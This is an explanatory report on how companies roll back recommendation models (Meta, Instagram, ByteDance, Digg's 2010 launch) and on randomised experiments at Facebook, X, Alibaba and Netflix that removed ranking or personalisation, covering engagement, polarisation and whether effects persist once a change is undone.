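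### A rollback, step by step

Suppose that a company is replacing version 7 of a ranking model with version 8 and wants to be able to go back.

The engineers begin by saving everything version 7 needs: its parameters (the numbers it learned in training), the code that computes its inputs, its settings and a list of the models it works with. The settings are easy to neglect. Sculley and colleagues give as examples one input that the company logged wrongly for four days, another that did not exist before a certain date, and a third whose code had to change when the log format changed. Without a record of such details, version 7 may run without errors but give wrong answers.

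Engineers next test whether version 8 can handle the load. Meta replays recorded traffic to a copy of the new service until it becomes too slow or makes too many errors, then tries the new version on a small share of live traffic. In Meta's most careful procedure, engineers check the model for tens of minutes, load it on 10 per cent of the machines that make predictions, and wait 15 minutes before updating the rest. For less risky updates, they may wait one minute, or send the update at once and rely on a fast rollback if it fails. Fifteen minutes is long enough to notice a crash or absurd predictions, but too short to notice that people are slowly coming to dislike their feeds.

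Measuring slow effects requires a holdout group, a set of users whom the company keeps on version 7 for weeks or months. Instagram's registry has entries for holdout models as well as baselines. A holdout also helps keep rollback possible, because engineers know that version 7 still works as long as somebody is using it. If only 1 per cent of users are on it, though, the company still has to find machines for the other 99 per cent before it can move them back.

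The company also needs a trigger, a measurement that tells engineers when to reverse the change. Instagram watches two for each kind of prediction:

calibration = predicted click rate / actual click rate

normalised entropy = model's average log loss / average log loss from always predicting the overall click rate

Log loss penalises wrong predictions, most heavily when the model was confident. A model that predicts that users will click on 6 per cent of items when they click on 5 per cent has a calibration of 1.2. A normalised entropy of 1 means that the model is no better than guessing the average every time, and lower values are better. If either number leaves its normal range for any of the model's predictions, Instagram classes the whole model as unstable. After introducing these alerts, its teams found faults that they had previously missed.

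Both numbers measure how well the model predicts behaviour, so a model that accurately predicts which posts will keep an unhappy teenager scrolling would pass.

If version 8 was still an experiment, the company may only need to send users back to the baseline. Once version 8 has replaced version 7 everywhere, the company needs machines to run the old model again. Meta gives the example of a service that needs 500 copies but does not have 500 spare places to run them. Engineers would start about 20 per cent of the new copies, move 20 per cent of the traffic, shut down 20 per cent of the old copies to free their machines, and repeat. Reversing such a launch took hours for each stage. Meta has since automated launches, which now take hours instead of days.

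After the rollback, the engineers check that version 7 is behaving as it did before. They compare its predictions with what users do, and check the other systems that read its scores. Some of these may have adapted to version 8 and will have to readapt to version 7.

### What defeats a rollback

This procedure assumes that version 7 is fixed, but many recommenders never stop training. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. The paper says that a recommendation product ByteDance sells to other businesses uses the system, but does not say that TikTok does. When somebody clicks or likes something, Monolith turns the action into a training example and updates the model. About once a minute, it copies the embeddings that have changed to the machines that serve users. It updates the rest of the network, which changes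 more slowly, once a day. Because the models take up several terabytes, ByteDance saves a full copy only once a day.

If ByteDance had to restore a whole model, the latest full copy could therefore be almost a day old. Liu and colleagues found that a model from the previous day works "embarrassingly well", but they were considering a failure of one server in a thousand. By their figures, such a failure happens about every ten days and loses a day of learning for 15,000 of 15 million users, whereas restoring yesterday's copy on every server would affect all 15 million.

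Two of their experiments come closer to that case. The first used public data on ad clicks, with five days for training and two for testing. It measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. A model updated every 30 minutes scored 79.80 per cent, only slightly above the 79.43 per cent for one that stayed fixed. But in the second, on one of ByteDance's live advertising models, continuous training improved AUC by 14 to 18 per cent on each of seven days. A slightly old model may be almost as good as a new one in some services and much worse in others.

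The problem grows with the age of the copy. A model saved a month ago has no embeddings for users or videos added since. Engineers can avoid this by keeping version 7's design and retraining it on recent data, and Monolith can train on stored history as well as live clicks. This restores the old design, but the recent data are still responses to what version 8 recommended.

Meta's engineers found that many models predict just as well when some parts are newer than others, so they update the important parts often and leave the rest for later. The combination of parts serving users at a given moment may therefore never have been saved as a single file. An approximate copy is good enough for most rollbacks, but an investigator would find it harder to work out exactly why a particular user saw a particular post.

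Embeddings can also cause problems when engineers roll back only part of a model. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes the "two towers" networks used for Instagram's Explore page, in which one part produces a vector for the user and the other a vector for each item. The vectors have meaning only in relation to each other. Suppose that version 7 gives a keen cook the vector (1, 0), cooking videos (1, 0) and golf videos (0, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the cook a score of 1 for cooking and 0 for golf. Version 8, after fresh training, might reverse the arrangement, with (0, 1) for the cook and for cooking, and (1, 0) for golf, and work equally well. But if engineers restore only the user half of version 7, the cook's old vector gives a score of 0 for cooking and 1 for golf, so the system recommends golf videos.

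The company therefore has to restore both halves and use the old version to compute vectors for everything uploaded since. Any other system that uses the vectors has to return to the old ones too. TikTok's separation from ByteDance's systems in the United States also raised the question of which parts must move together.

Missing inputs can also stop an old model from working. In an example from Sculley and colleagues, a shop changes its product numbers but leaves both the old and new numbers as inputs to its model. The model keeps using the old numbers for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills them in, and the predictions for those products go wrong. A rollback can fail in the same way even if the current model works, because version 7 may need an input that the company stopped collecting after it released version 8.

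### Digg's launch without a way back

Digg was a popular website where users voted news stories onto a shared front page. In August 2010 it launched version 4, a complete rewrite meant to give each user a personalised page instead. The company had also moved from MySQL to Cassandra, a quite different type of database. Internet News' *Digg Dumps MySQL for Cassandra* (2010) had reported in March that most of the site's functions now used Cassandra.

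In *Digg's v4 launch* (2018), Will Larson, an engineer who had joined Digg shortly before the launch, writes that the company did not have enough machines to run both versions, so it wiped the old site's servers and installed the new software on them. The switch had already begun when somebody asked, at about ten in the morning, when it would start. The new site did not come up properly. The engineers had no rollback plan, so they decided to carry on, and an hour later the old installation was completely gone.

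Most pages failed to load because the new database could not handle the load. The engineers put a temporary store in front of it, which got much of the site working for visitors who had not logged in. Users who logged in still saw error pages because their default page was the new personalised feed, MyNews. At the end of that day, the team changed the default to TopNews, which showed everyone the same list. People could then log in and use the site.

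Digg could not restore its old version but could switch off personalisation on the first day, because it had a fallback that did not depend on the broken part. Larson and a colleague then rewrote MyNews over two days to use another database. Engineers still had to restart every process about every four hours, and took a month to find the cause. A list that should have started empty for each request kept the names from earlier requests and grew until a single request fetched tens of thousands of users.

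Digg had safer ways to release smaller changes. Larson's *Digg v4's Architecture and Development Processes* explains that engineers could release a user-facing change to a few users first, or disable it if it caused trouble. They also ran new background features under real load before anyone could see them. None of this helped when the whole site changed at once and the old servers were no longer available.

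Users wanted the old Digg back, and the company gradually restored parts of it, which had to work on the new system. In a statement quoted by The Mary Sue, Digg said it had brought back the list of upcoming stories and begun to recover old user profiles, and it promised to restore the button for voting stories down.

Larson wrote his account about eight years later and may have misremembered some details. But Digg's co-founder Kevin Rose described the same crashes at the time, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Digg Downtime Debacle Debated*. Rose also said that version 3 had reached the limit of what its technology could handle. Larson came to think that the company, which was losing money every month, had been right to launch but had done so recklessly. Keeping the old site ready would have required more machines, which Digg was not going to get in time.

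### What companies choose to publish

Larson had left Digg by the time he told this story. Engineers who write about their current employer's systems usually need its permission, and they have less reason to describe a disaster. *Journey to 1000 models* reports that Instagram went from a few model launches a week to more than ten, but not how many launches it reversed. The CLEAR paper omits how many users took part in the removal study. At Netflix, Guo, Tong and colleagues say they present only a few representative cases from a widely used method. One of those cases is a fault, but one that the new method caught, when a sudden dip in one title's results led engineers to training data that had been wrongly assigned.

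These papers are reliable enough about how the systems work, since other engineers read them in order to copy the designs. They are a poor basis for estimating how often things go wrong. An outsider cannot tell from them what share of Instagram's rollbacks fail or how long Meta keeps an old model ready to run.

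## Randomised experiments: what happens when ranking or personalisation is removed

A randomised experiment removes the recommender for people chosen by chance, so a clear difference between them and those who keep it is due to the change and not to one group's preference for a simpler feed. Facebook, Twitter and Alibaba have run such experiments on ranking or personalisation. Netflix has withheld two months of improvements and used a statistical model to estimate the loss from a larger change. The losses range from less than 0.5% to about 80%, and in one test Facebook earned more from advertising with its ranking almost switched off.

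### Social feeds without ranking

In February 2018, a Facebook researcher turned off nearly all the ranking in the News Feed for 0.05 per cent of users. Fortune's *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (2018) reported that Facebook had 1.4 billion daily users, so roughly 700,000 of them would have been in the test on a normal day. The result became public in October 2021, when *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) described it from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had leaked.

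Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* quotes the findings at length. Engagement dropped significantly, and people hid 50 per cent more posts. They saw more from Facebook groups and twice as many posts from public pages they did not follow, often because a friend had commented there. They also scrolled for longer, looking for something interesting, and saw more advertisements, so Facebook's advertising income rose. Engagement here presumably means likes, comments and similar actions, since time in the feed went up.

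Income rose in this test, unlike in the earlier example, where a reader gets bored after 150 posts and sees fewer ads. Techdirt argued that a company interested only in profit should therefore consider turning ranking off, but accepted that annoyed users might eventually leave. Facebook kept its ranking, which suggests that its managers expected users to leave or cared about more than immediate income. The published account does not give the length of the test or the size of the increase. Facebook had changed the ranked feed only a few weeks earlier to encourage interaction between people, and Mark Zuckerberg had warned that time on the site would probably fall.

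A much better documented test took place during the 2020 US election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the test, which Meta and university researchers ran together. The team recruited US adults through invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, a random group of these volunteers saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual ranking. Participants answered up to five surveys and could let the researchers track their activity on other apps.

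People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms, and they liked, commented and reshared less. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) gives a figure of 73 per cent less time per day, but this looks like a misreading. Iyer also describes a companion experiment that hid reshared posts, in which the control group spent 73 per cent more time on Facebook than the average American user. The control groups in the two experiments had identical shares of like-minded and opposing content in their feeds, so they were probably the same people.

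The participants were therefore unusually heavy users. Guess and colleagues weighted their results by characteristics such as friend count and days active to better represent the wider population. That helps, but it cannot correct for other factors that lead people to join a study. In the companion experiment, only 1.3 per cent of those who saw the invitation agreed to take part.

Hiding only the reshared posts did little to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. People without them still spent 64 per cent more time than the average user, about 5 per cent less than the control group, and they did not move to other apps in any significant number. Removing the ranking did send people to other apps. Joshua Tucker, one of the project's leaders, said in Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that people with a chronological Facebook feed used Instagram more, and those with a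 chronological Instagram feed turned to TikTok.

Iyer puts the increase over the 91-day study at 36 per cent (2.19 hours) for TikTok and 20 per cent (5.63 hours) for YouTube. That is about a minute and a half a day on TikTok and just under four minutes on YouTube. Meta also owns Instagram, so it kept some of the time that Facebook lost, but it would not have kept the time that went to TikTok.

Twitter's experiment lasted longer than either of these. When the company introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random holdout group of users on the chronological feed, and it was still doing so years later. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár and colleagues used this group, which had nearly two million active accounts a day, to measure how much ranking increased the reach of politicians' posts. In six of the seven countries they studied, ranking helped the mainstream right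 more than the mainstream left. The paper does not estimate how much user time or income Twitter lost by keeping the holdout group on the old feed. The users who most disliked that feed may also have left over the years, which would make those who remained an unfair comparison.

Twitter has since become X and replaced its ranking system, and a later experiment there looked at what persists after users change feeds. Facebook and Instagram have also changed a great deal. With its October 2024 results, Meta credited AI improvements with raising time spent by 8 per cent on Facebook and 6 per cent on Instagram, according to NDTV's *AI-Driven Algorithm Increases Screen Time Of Facebook, Instagram Users*. Friends now supply so little of what people watch on either app that a chronological feed would probably reduce time spent there more today than it did in 2020.

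### What the chronological feed contained

The chronological feed changed which posts the 2020 volunteers saw as well as their order, because few people read to the bottom of a feed. On Facebook, 48.1 per cent of what people saw in the chronological feed came from like-minded sources, compared with 53.7 per cent in the ranked feed. The share from sources on the other political side was also lower in the chronological feed, at 18.7 per cent compared with 20.7 per cent, while more came from moderate friends and pages with mixed audiences. On both platforms, people saw more political content in the chronological feed than in the ranked one.

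When ranking was removed, the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose by more than two thirds, while the share of uncivil content fell by almost half. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* explains that untrustworthy content rose because Meta's ranking demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation, and removing the ranking ended this demotion. The fall in uncivil content suggests that the ranking had also been promoting some uncivil posts.

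Guess and colleagues had predicted that the chronological feed would make people less polarised, less well informed about the campaign and less politically active. After three months, they found no significant change in polarisation over issues, dislike of the other party, political knowledge or turnout. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president for global affairs, said the project had found little evidence that key platform features alone cause harmful polarisation (Klepper, 2023, *‘It’s not simple’*).

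Clegg claims more than the experiment can support. By 2020 these users had had ranked feeds for years, and removing ranking for three months during an election may not undo whatever effects it had already had. They also got political news from television, friends and other websites. The flat result over three months is evidence that switching ranking off is unlikely to calm people down quickly, but it provides little evidence about whether ranking helped to divide them in the first place.

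Ranked posts do seem to provoke people in the moment. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* asked Twitter users how they felt about each political side after reading individual posts. Posts chosen by engagement-based ranking left people warmer towards their own side and colder towards the other than posts from the chronological feed did. The Facebook research may have found no such effect because these reactions fade within minutes, or because they build up too slowly for a three-month study to detect.

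### A control group whose feed kept changing

The most serious criticism of the 2020 study concerns the ranked feed used as the comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, which reached the control group during the experiment. The ranked feed may therefore have contained less misinformation than usual.

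Bagchi and colleagues used separate Meta data on how often people viewed links to more than a thousand news outlets. The share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24 per cent lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021 than at other times. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the emergency changes could explain a considerable part of that gap.

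By a rough calculation, the ranked feed would have contained less untrustworthy material than the chronological feed even without the emergency changes, but the gap would have been smaller than 41 per cent. With the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed set at 100, the share in the ranked feed was 59.1. If the emergency changes cut the ranked figure by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, ordinary ranking would have given 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78, a gap of 22 per cent. But 40 of the experiment's 91 days came before the election. If the cut applied only to the other 51 days, ordinary ranking would have given about 68, a gap of 32 per cent.

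Both versions attribute the whole 24 per cent to Meta's changes, but their true effect may be larger or smaller. A surge of election rumours, for example, could have hidden some of the improvement. Bagchi and colleagues also used ratings of news outlets to identify untrustworthy content, while Guess and colleagues counted any post from a user with two or more reports for misinformation.

The timing of the changes does not fully match the improvement that Bagchi and colleagues measured either. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63 changes, drawing on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. One of them reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the software's confidence that it was hateful or incited violence, so a post with a 30 per cent chance of breaking the rules lost 30 per cent of its reach. Meta lifted this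 measure in early December and brought it back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. It lifted another, against claims of voter fraud, on 30 November. The improvement nevertheless lasted until March. Either some of the 51 measures that the memo leaves out caused much of it, or something else changed in the news that people were sharing.

Guess and colleagues stand by their results. They wrote in the original article that a different ranking system might have produced different findings, and Jackson reports their reply that they had always presented a more complicated picture than Meta did. This is a fair answer to the charge of overclaiming, but readers could not have known from the article that the comparison feed changed partway through. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the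 changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. Wagner had earlier called the studies rigorous, while warning that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

The criticism matters most for the findings on misinformation. It casts less doubt on the fall in time spent, which the experiment may even have understated. Some Facebook employees claimed that the company dropped the emergency measures because they held back growth. If the measures did hold back growth, the control group had a less absorbing feed than usual, and switching from ordinary ranking to a chronological feed would have reduced time spent by more than the experiment found.

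### Shopping without personal data

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on the home page of Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform. To simulate a strict privacy law, the company kept recommending products there but stopped using personal data to choose them for 555,800 randomly selected customers. Clicks fell by about 75 per cent and the value of sales by about 81 per cent. Since only the home page changed, these figures are best read as the loss from its recommendations, not the loss to Alibaba as a whole.

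Without personal data, the software recommended a narrower set of products, and small specialist merchants suffered most. Suppose 2 per cent of a shop's customers fish, and one angler in 50 buys a certain rod on seeing it. Showing the rod on the home page to 1,000 anglers sells 20. If the shop shows it to 1,000 random customers instead, only 20 of them fish, and the merchant will probably sell none. A merchant selling phone chargers, which nine customers in ten can use, loses only a tenth of its sales from the same change. A shop that has to show everyone the same products will therefore soon drop the rod from its home page and keep the charger.

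Three of the five authors worked at Alibaba, which had an interest in showing that privacy rules are expensive. The sample is large enough to make a chance result very unlikely, and *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* later passed peer review and appeared in *Management Science*. However, the experiment tested only the sudden removal of personal data from a page designed around it. With a year to prepare, Alibaba's engineers might have built something better for customers they knew nothing about, using the season, the time of day or products chosen by an editor.

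### Netflix's simulated switch-off

Netflix's best-known estimates of its recommender's effect come from a simulation, so no subscriber lost the recommender. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model from 35 days of viewing by about two million US users in February and March 2025. These users could choose among some 7,000 titles. The researchers then calculated how viewing would change if the home page picked titles in a simpler way.

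For each day, the model gives the probability that a user plays a particular title *j*:

P(j) = w_j / (1 + Σ w_k), where w_j = exp(taste_j + bonus_j)

The sum covers every title in the catalogue, and the 1 stands for watching nothing on Netflix that day. Taste measures how well the title suits this user, based on what they have watched before. The bonus is zero unless the home page recommends the title, and is larger the more prominently the title is placed.

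Suppose a catalogue has only two titles, and for one user a thriller has a weight of 0.14, a romance 0.02 and watching nothing 1. With no recommendation, the chance that the user watches something is 0.16 / 1.16, or 14 per cent. Suppose a recommendation triples a title's weight, which is close to the average effect that Zielnicki and colleagues found. Recommending the thriller raises the chance to 0.44 / 1.44, or 31 per cent, but recommending the romance raises it only to 17 per cent. A simpler recommender leads to less viewing because it recommends the romance too often.

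Netflix recommends thrillers to people who like thrillers, and many of them would have found those films anyway, so it is hard to separate the effect of a recommendation from the user's taste. Netflix adds a small amount of random variation to its recommendations so that it can learn from users' responses, and Zielnicki and colleagues relied on this variation. They treated two users with the same history as comparable if one happened to see a title on the home page and the other did not.

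| What replaces the current recommender | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, a standard method of ten years earlier | −4% | +37.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Titles chosen at random | −16% | −2.5% |

Engagement is the chance that a user plays anything on a given day. The last column uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of titles' shares of viewing and rises when a few hits take more of the total. A popularity list would therefore reduce viewing on Netflix somewhat and direct much more of the remaining viewing to the same few titles. Moderately popular titles gain most from the current system, because each has a large potential audience that might not find it without help.

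To check the model, Netflix ran an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, it showed each group more of one kind of title, such as films or unscripted programmes, and less of others. The model predicted well how viewing would shift between titles, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results. But the changes to what users saw were no larger than those in Netflix's routine tests, so the model may still be wrong about a much larger change, such as filling the home page with random titles.

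The true losses are probably larger. The simulation assumes that people go on trusting the home page even when it recommends titles at random, so each recommendation keeps its full bonus. In practice, they would soon learn to ignore it. However, the simulation used a plain, untuned version of matrix factorisation, which overstates the loss from switching to that method, since Netflix would presumably get better results if it had to rely on it.

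Even so, the figures of 12 and 16 per cent are low compared with the 80 per cent or so of viewing that Netflix says starts from a recommendation. In the simulation, most of that viewing still happens, because people find something else on the home page, search for a title or carry on with a series they have already begun. The gap is a good reason to be suspicious of any claim that a recommender "drives" most of what people watch or buy, including claims based on figures like the 80 per cent.

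Five of the six people who produced these estimates were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth had been a paid contractor. They published the method and the comparison with the experiment, but outsiders can't rerun the analysis without Netflix's data.

### Two months of updates withheld

Netflix's follow-up measured the effect of a small rollback on real subscribers. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, by Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), all Netflix employees, reports an experiment on 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the experiment.

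By every measure of viewing, the group with the updates watched a little more:

| Measure | Gain from the updates |
|---|---|
| Days with at least one play | 0.21% |
| Hours viewed | 0.37% |
| Number of plays | 0.62% |
| Number of different titles played | 1.2% |

If Netflix had gone back to a two-month-old recommender in April 2025, it would thus have lost only 0.21 per cent of its viewing hours, though at Netflix's size that may still be a lot of money. Aridor and colleagues compare the loss with a 2015 estimate by two Netflix executives, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who valued the step from a popularity list to matrix factorisation at more than $1 billion. The step from matrix factorisation to today's system is worth about as much, and the 0.21 per cent loss is about 5 per cent of that second step.

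The two Netflix papers' results are hard to reconcile. An improvement of 0.21 per cent every two months would add up to about 13 per cent over ten years, but the simulated gain over a ten-year-old method is only 4 per cent. The simulation may underestimate the gain, as its authors suspect. Netflix may have improved its system faster in early 2025 than in an average year. Some improvements may also stop mattering once later ones replace them, in which case adding up the gains from each period exaggerates the loss from going back ten years.

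### Why the costs differ so much

The losses differ partly because of how much of the service each experiment changed. Alibaba altered one page and measured only what came from that page. If a shop gets 20 per cent of its sales from home page recommendations and loses 81 per cent of these, it loses about 16 per cent of its total sales. If half of the lost buyers find what they want through search, it loses about 8 per cent. Netflix counted plays from every source, including search. A loss of 81 per cent on one page and 12 per cent across a whole service may therefore come from quite similar recommenders.

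The fallback matters at least as much. In the Netflix simulation, with the same users, catalogue and measure, the loss is four times as large when the fallback is random titles as when it is matrix factorisation. Facebook's 2018 test used a poor fallback that let through many posts from public pages people had not chosen to follow. Facebook normally holds these posts back because users complain about them so often. A simple rule could have blocked them without a ranking model, and might have prevented much of the annoyance.

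| Source | What the company took away | Fallback | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techdirt | Nearly all ranking on Facebook | Mostly unranked posts, including some from pages users did not follow | Engagement down, ad income up |
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking on Facebook and Instagram | Newest posts first | Time spent substantially down |
| Sun and colleagues | Personal data on Alibaba's home page | Products chosen without personal data | Sales value down about 81% |
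| Zielnicki and colleagues | Netflix's current recommender, in a simulation | Three simpler recommenders | Chance of any play in a day down 4% to 16% |
| Aridor and colleagues | Two months of Netflix updates | The recommender as it was before | Viewing hours down about 0.4% |

The measured effect also depends on what companies choose to count. The two months of updates at Netflix raised days with a play by 0.21 per cent and the number of different titles played by 1.2 per cent. Days with a play respond weakly because a subscriber who gives up after one film counts the same as one who watches three. Alibaba measured clicks and sales, which respond quickly when a page shows the wrong things. At Facebook in 2018, the switch-off looked like a success when judged by advertising income alone but a failure when judged by hidden posts.

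An experiment's length can change its result in either direction, because people who lose a recommender may slowly improve the fallback by following more accounts, or may put up with it for a month and then leave. Netflix saw no sign that subscribers were adapting to the older recommender, since the gap between its two groups held steady or grew over the 60 days. But many subscribers pay by the month, so the 35 days of data behind the simulation cover only one or two renewal decisions and would hardly show cancellations that eventually result from reduced viewing.

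The effect of a switch-off probably also depends on what else people can do with their time. Someone bored with Instagram can open TikTok for free, and some of the 2020 volunteers did. A Netflix subscriber has already paid for the month and is likely to look a little harder for something to watch. This would make a switch-off more harmful to a free app than to a subscription service, at least at first, though none of these experiments tested this directly.

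### What stays the same when one user switches off

In each of these experiments, nearly everyone outside the test group kept the existing recommender, so the results are weaker evidence of what would happen if it were switched off for everyone.

Facebook's extra advertising income per user in the test is weak evidence of what it would earn if it switched ranking off for everyone. If people without ranking see 20 per cent more ads and make up 0.05 per cent of users, the total number of ads on Facebook rises by 0.01 per cent, and advertisers pay the usual price for each. If everybody saw 20 per cent more ads and advertisers kept the same total budget, the price of an ad would fall by a sixth and Facebook would earn no more. Advertisers would probably increase their budgets somewhat, because the extra ads would sell some extra goods.

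Creators did not change what they made in any of the experiments either. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this as a limit of the 2020 study, because ranking may shape attitudes by rewarding certain kinds of post. The volunteers with a chronological feed still read posts written for people with ranked feeds. If everybody saw the newest posts first, angry headlines would lose some of their advantage and frequent posting would gain one, but nobody knows whether readers would find that an improvement.

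Friends and followed accounts matter in a similar way. In 2020, a person with the chronological feed used Facebook less, but most of that person's friends still had ranked feeds and went on posting as usual. If they had also used Facebook less, there would have been fewer new posts to read, and the person might have cut back further. Let *d* be the percentage of time that one user loses when switched off alone, and *k* the further percentage that the user loses for every 1 per cent fall in friends' activity. If everyone is switched off, the total loss *L* satisfies

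L = d + kL, so L = d / (1 − k)

With invented values of 20 per cent for *d* and 0.3 for *k*, the total loss is about 29 per cent. If *k* is 0.6, it is 50 per cent. *k* could also be negative, for example if users with quieter friends spend more time looking for other things on the app. The total loss would then be smaller than in the experiment.

A test on scattered individuals measures *d* but not *k*. A company could learn something about *k* by switching off the recommender for whole groups of friends, or whole towns, and comparing them with others. This would capture most of the effects that spread between people who know each other, but it could miss changes in what creators make, since a singer with fans across the country would still make videos for the towns where the recommender was running.

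## Randomised experiments: what persists after a change is undone

A company that restores an old setting may not get the old results back. Suppose a user with a chronological feed follows 80 accounts. She tries a recommended feed for two months, follows 20 accounts she discovers there, and then returns to the chronological feed. If all the accounts post equally often, a fifth of the posts she now sees come from accounts she found through the recommender.

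Two experiments published in 2026 offer evidence on how much of a change's effect persists after the change is undone. One compared X users who turned the recommended feed on with others who turned it off. The other followed users of a Chinese video app for eight weeks after the company withdrew a small change to its ranking.

### Turning X's feed on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between the ranked For You feed and Following, which was then chronological, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues did not need X's help to run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In July 2023 they recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. They paid participants $2.50 for keeping to that feed and answering a second survey, which 4,965 people completed.

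Before the experiment, 76 per cent of these people had used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers analysed the two groups separately, comparing people who switched to the other feed with those who kept their original one.

Switching the algorithm on moved people towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations, on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size takes someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Some of the individual results, in per cent, were:

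| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities that match Republicans' | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Considers the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Has no positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

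The experiment is unlikely to have missed a large effect of switching the algorithm off. About three times as many people began with the algorithm as without it, so the estimate for switching off was more precise than the one for switching on. Switching off moved the combined index by an estimated 0.017 standard deviations in the conservative direction, and the published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.045 either way. A full reversal would have been 0.12 standard deviations in the opposite direction, far outside that range.

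Neither switch changed which party people identified with, or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other. The 2020 experiment on Meta's platforms showed no effect on these attitudes either. Among X users, the changes in opinion seem to have come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

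In the second survey, 85 per cent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who let the researchers check through a browser extension, 89 per cent were on it. Gauthier and colleagues counted everybody by assigned feed, whichever feed they had used. This keeps the comparison random but probably makes the effects look slightly smaller than they were. People who had to change feeds were a little more likely to drop out (22.7 per cent compared with 20.9 per cent), but the main findings still held in a test of how much this could have distorted the results.

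### The accounts people followed

The browser extension also saved the first 100 posts in each participant's two feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, For You contained about 20 per cent more conservative posts, 3 per cent more liberal ones and 27 per cent more from political activists. It contained 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations.

People who switched to For You became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones. Switching For You off made no significant difference to the kinds of account people followed. People who leave For You still see posts from the accounts they found there, which plausibly explains why their opinions did not move back either.

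Gauthier and colleagues tested this by comparing the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on For You with those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60 per cent, higher in the For You group's chronological feeds. The two groups had not differed in this way before the experiment. If the For You group had gone back to the chronological feed, they would have seen noticeably different posts from those they saw in July.

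This result is based on only 599 people who ran the extension at the end. If they were spread across the groups like the full sample, only about 70 of them had switched the algorithm on. The margin of error is therefore wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 percentage points.

### Nobody switched on and then off

The case for persistence combines results from two groups that started with different feeds, because the experiment did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Those who switched it off were already using it when the study began, and the researchers don't know what their opinions were before they first used it.

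The study did not move anyone from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one and back, so it provides only indirect evidence that the effects last after users switch back. Summaries of the study often miss this. Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) states that the effects "persist even after users return to a chronological feed", and Timothy Graham, an academic at the Queensland University of Technology, writes that the new following patterns endured after people switched back.

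The results have at least two possible explanations. The algorithm may have shifted its long-standing users before the study, and the accounts they followed may have kept them from shifting back. The table offers some support for this, because people who had just spent seven weeks on the algorithm gave answers close to those of people who had used it all along. Alternatively, the people who had stuck with X's default feed may have been different to begin with and never much affected by the algorithm, in which case switching it off had little to undo.

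People who had chosen the chronological feed were on average slightly older and better educated, and were more likely to use X for news. When Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, the difference between switching on and switching off remained. They accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might explain part of it.

A direct test would recruit only people with a chronological feed and divide them into three groups. Group A would keep that feed for fourteen weeks, group B would use the algorithm throughout, and group C would use it for seven weeks and then go back. The share of the effect that lasts would be

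(C − A) / (B − A)

where the letters stand for each group's average position at the end. If B ended 0.12 standard deviations from A, and C ended 0.06 from A, half of the effect would have survived seven weeks without the algorithm. Measuring it would take a lot of people. The original comparison had about 600 in each group, and its margin of error ran from 0.04 to 0.21. To measure an effect half as large with the same relative precision, researchers would need four times as many, or about 2,400 in each group.

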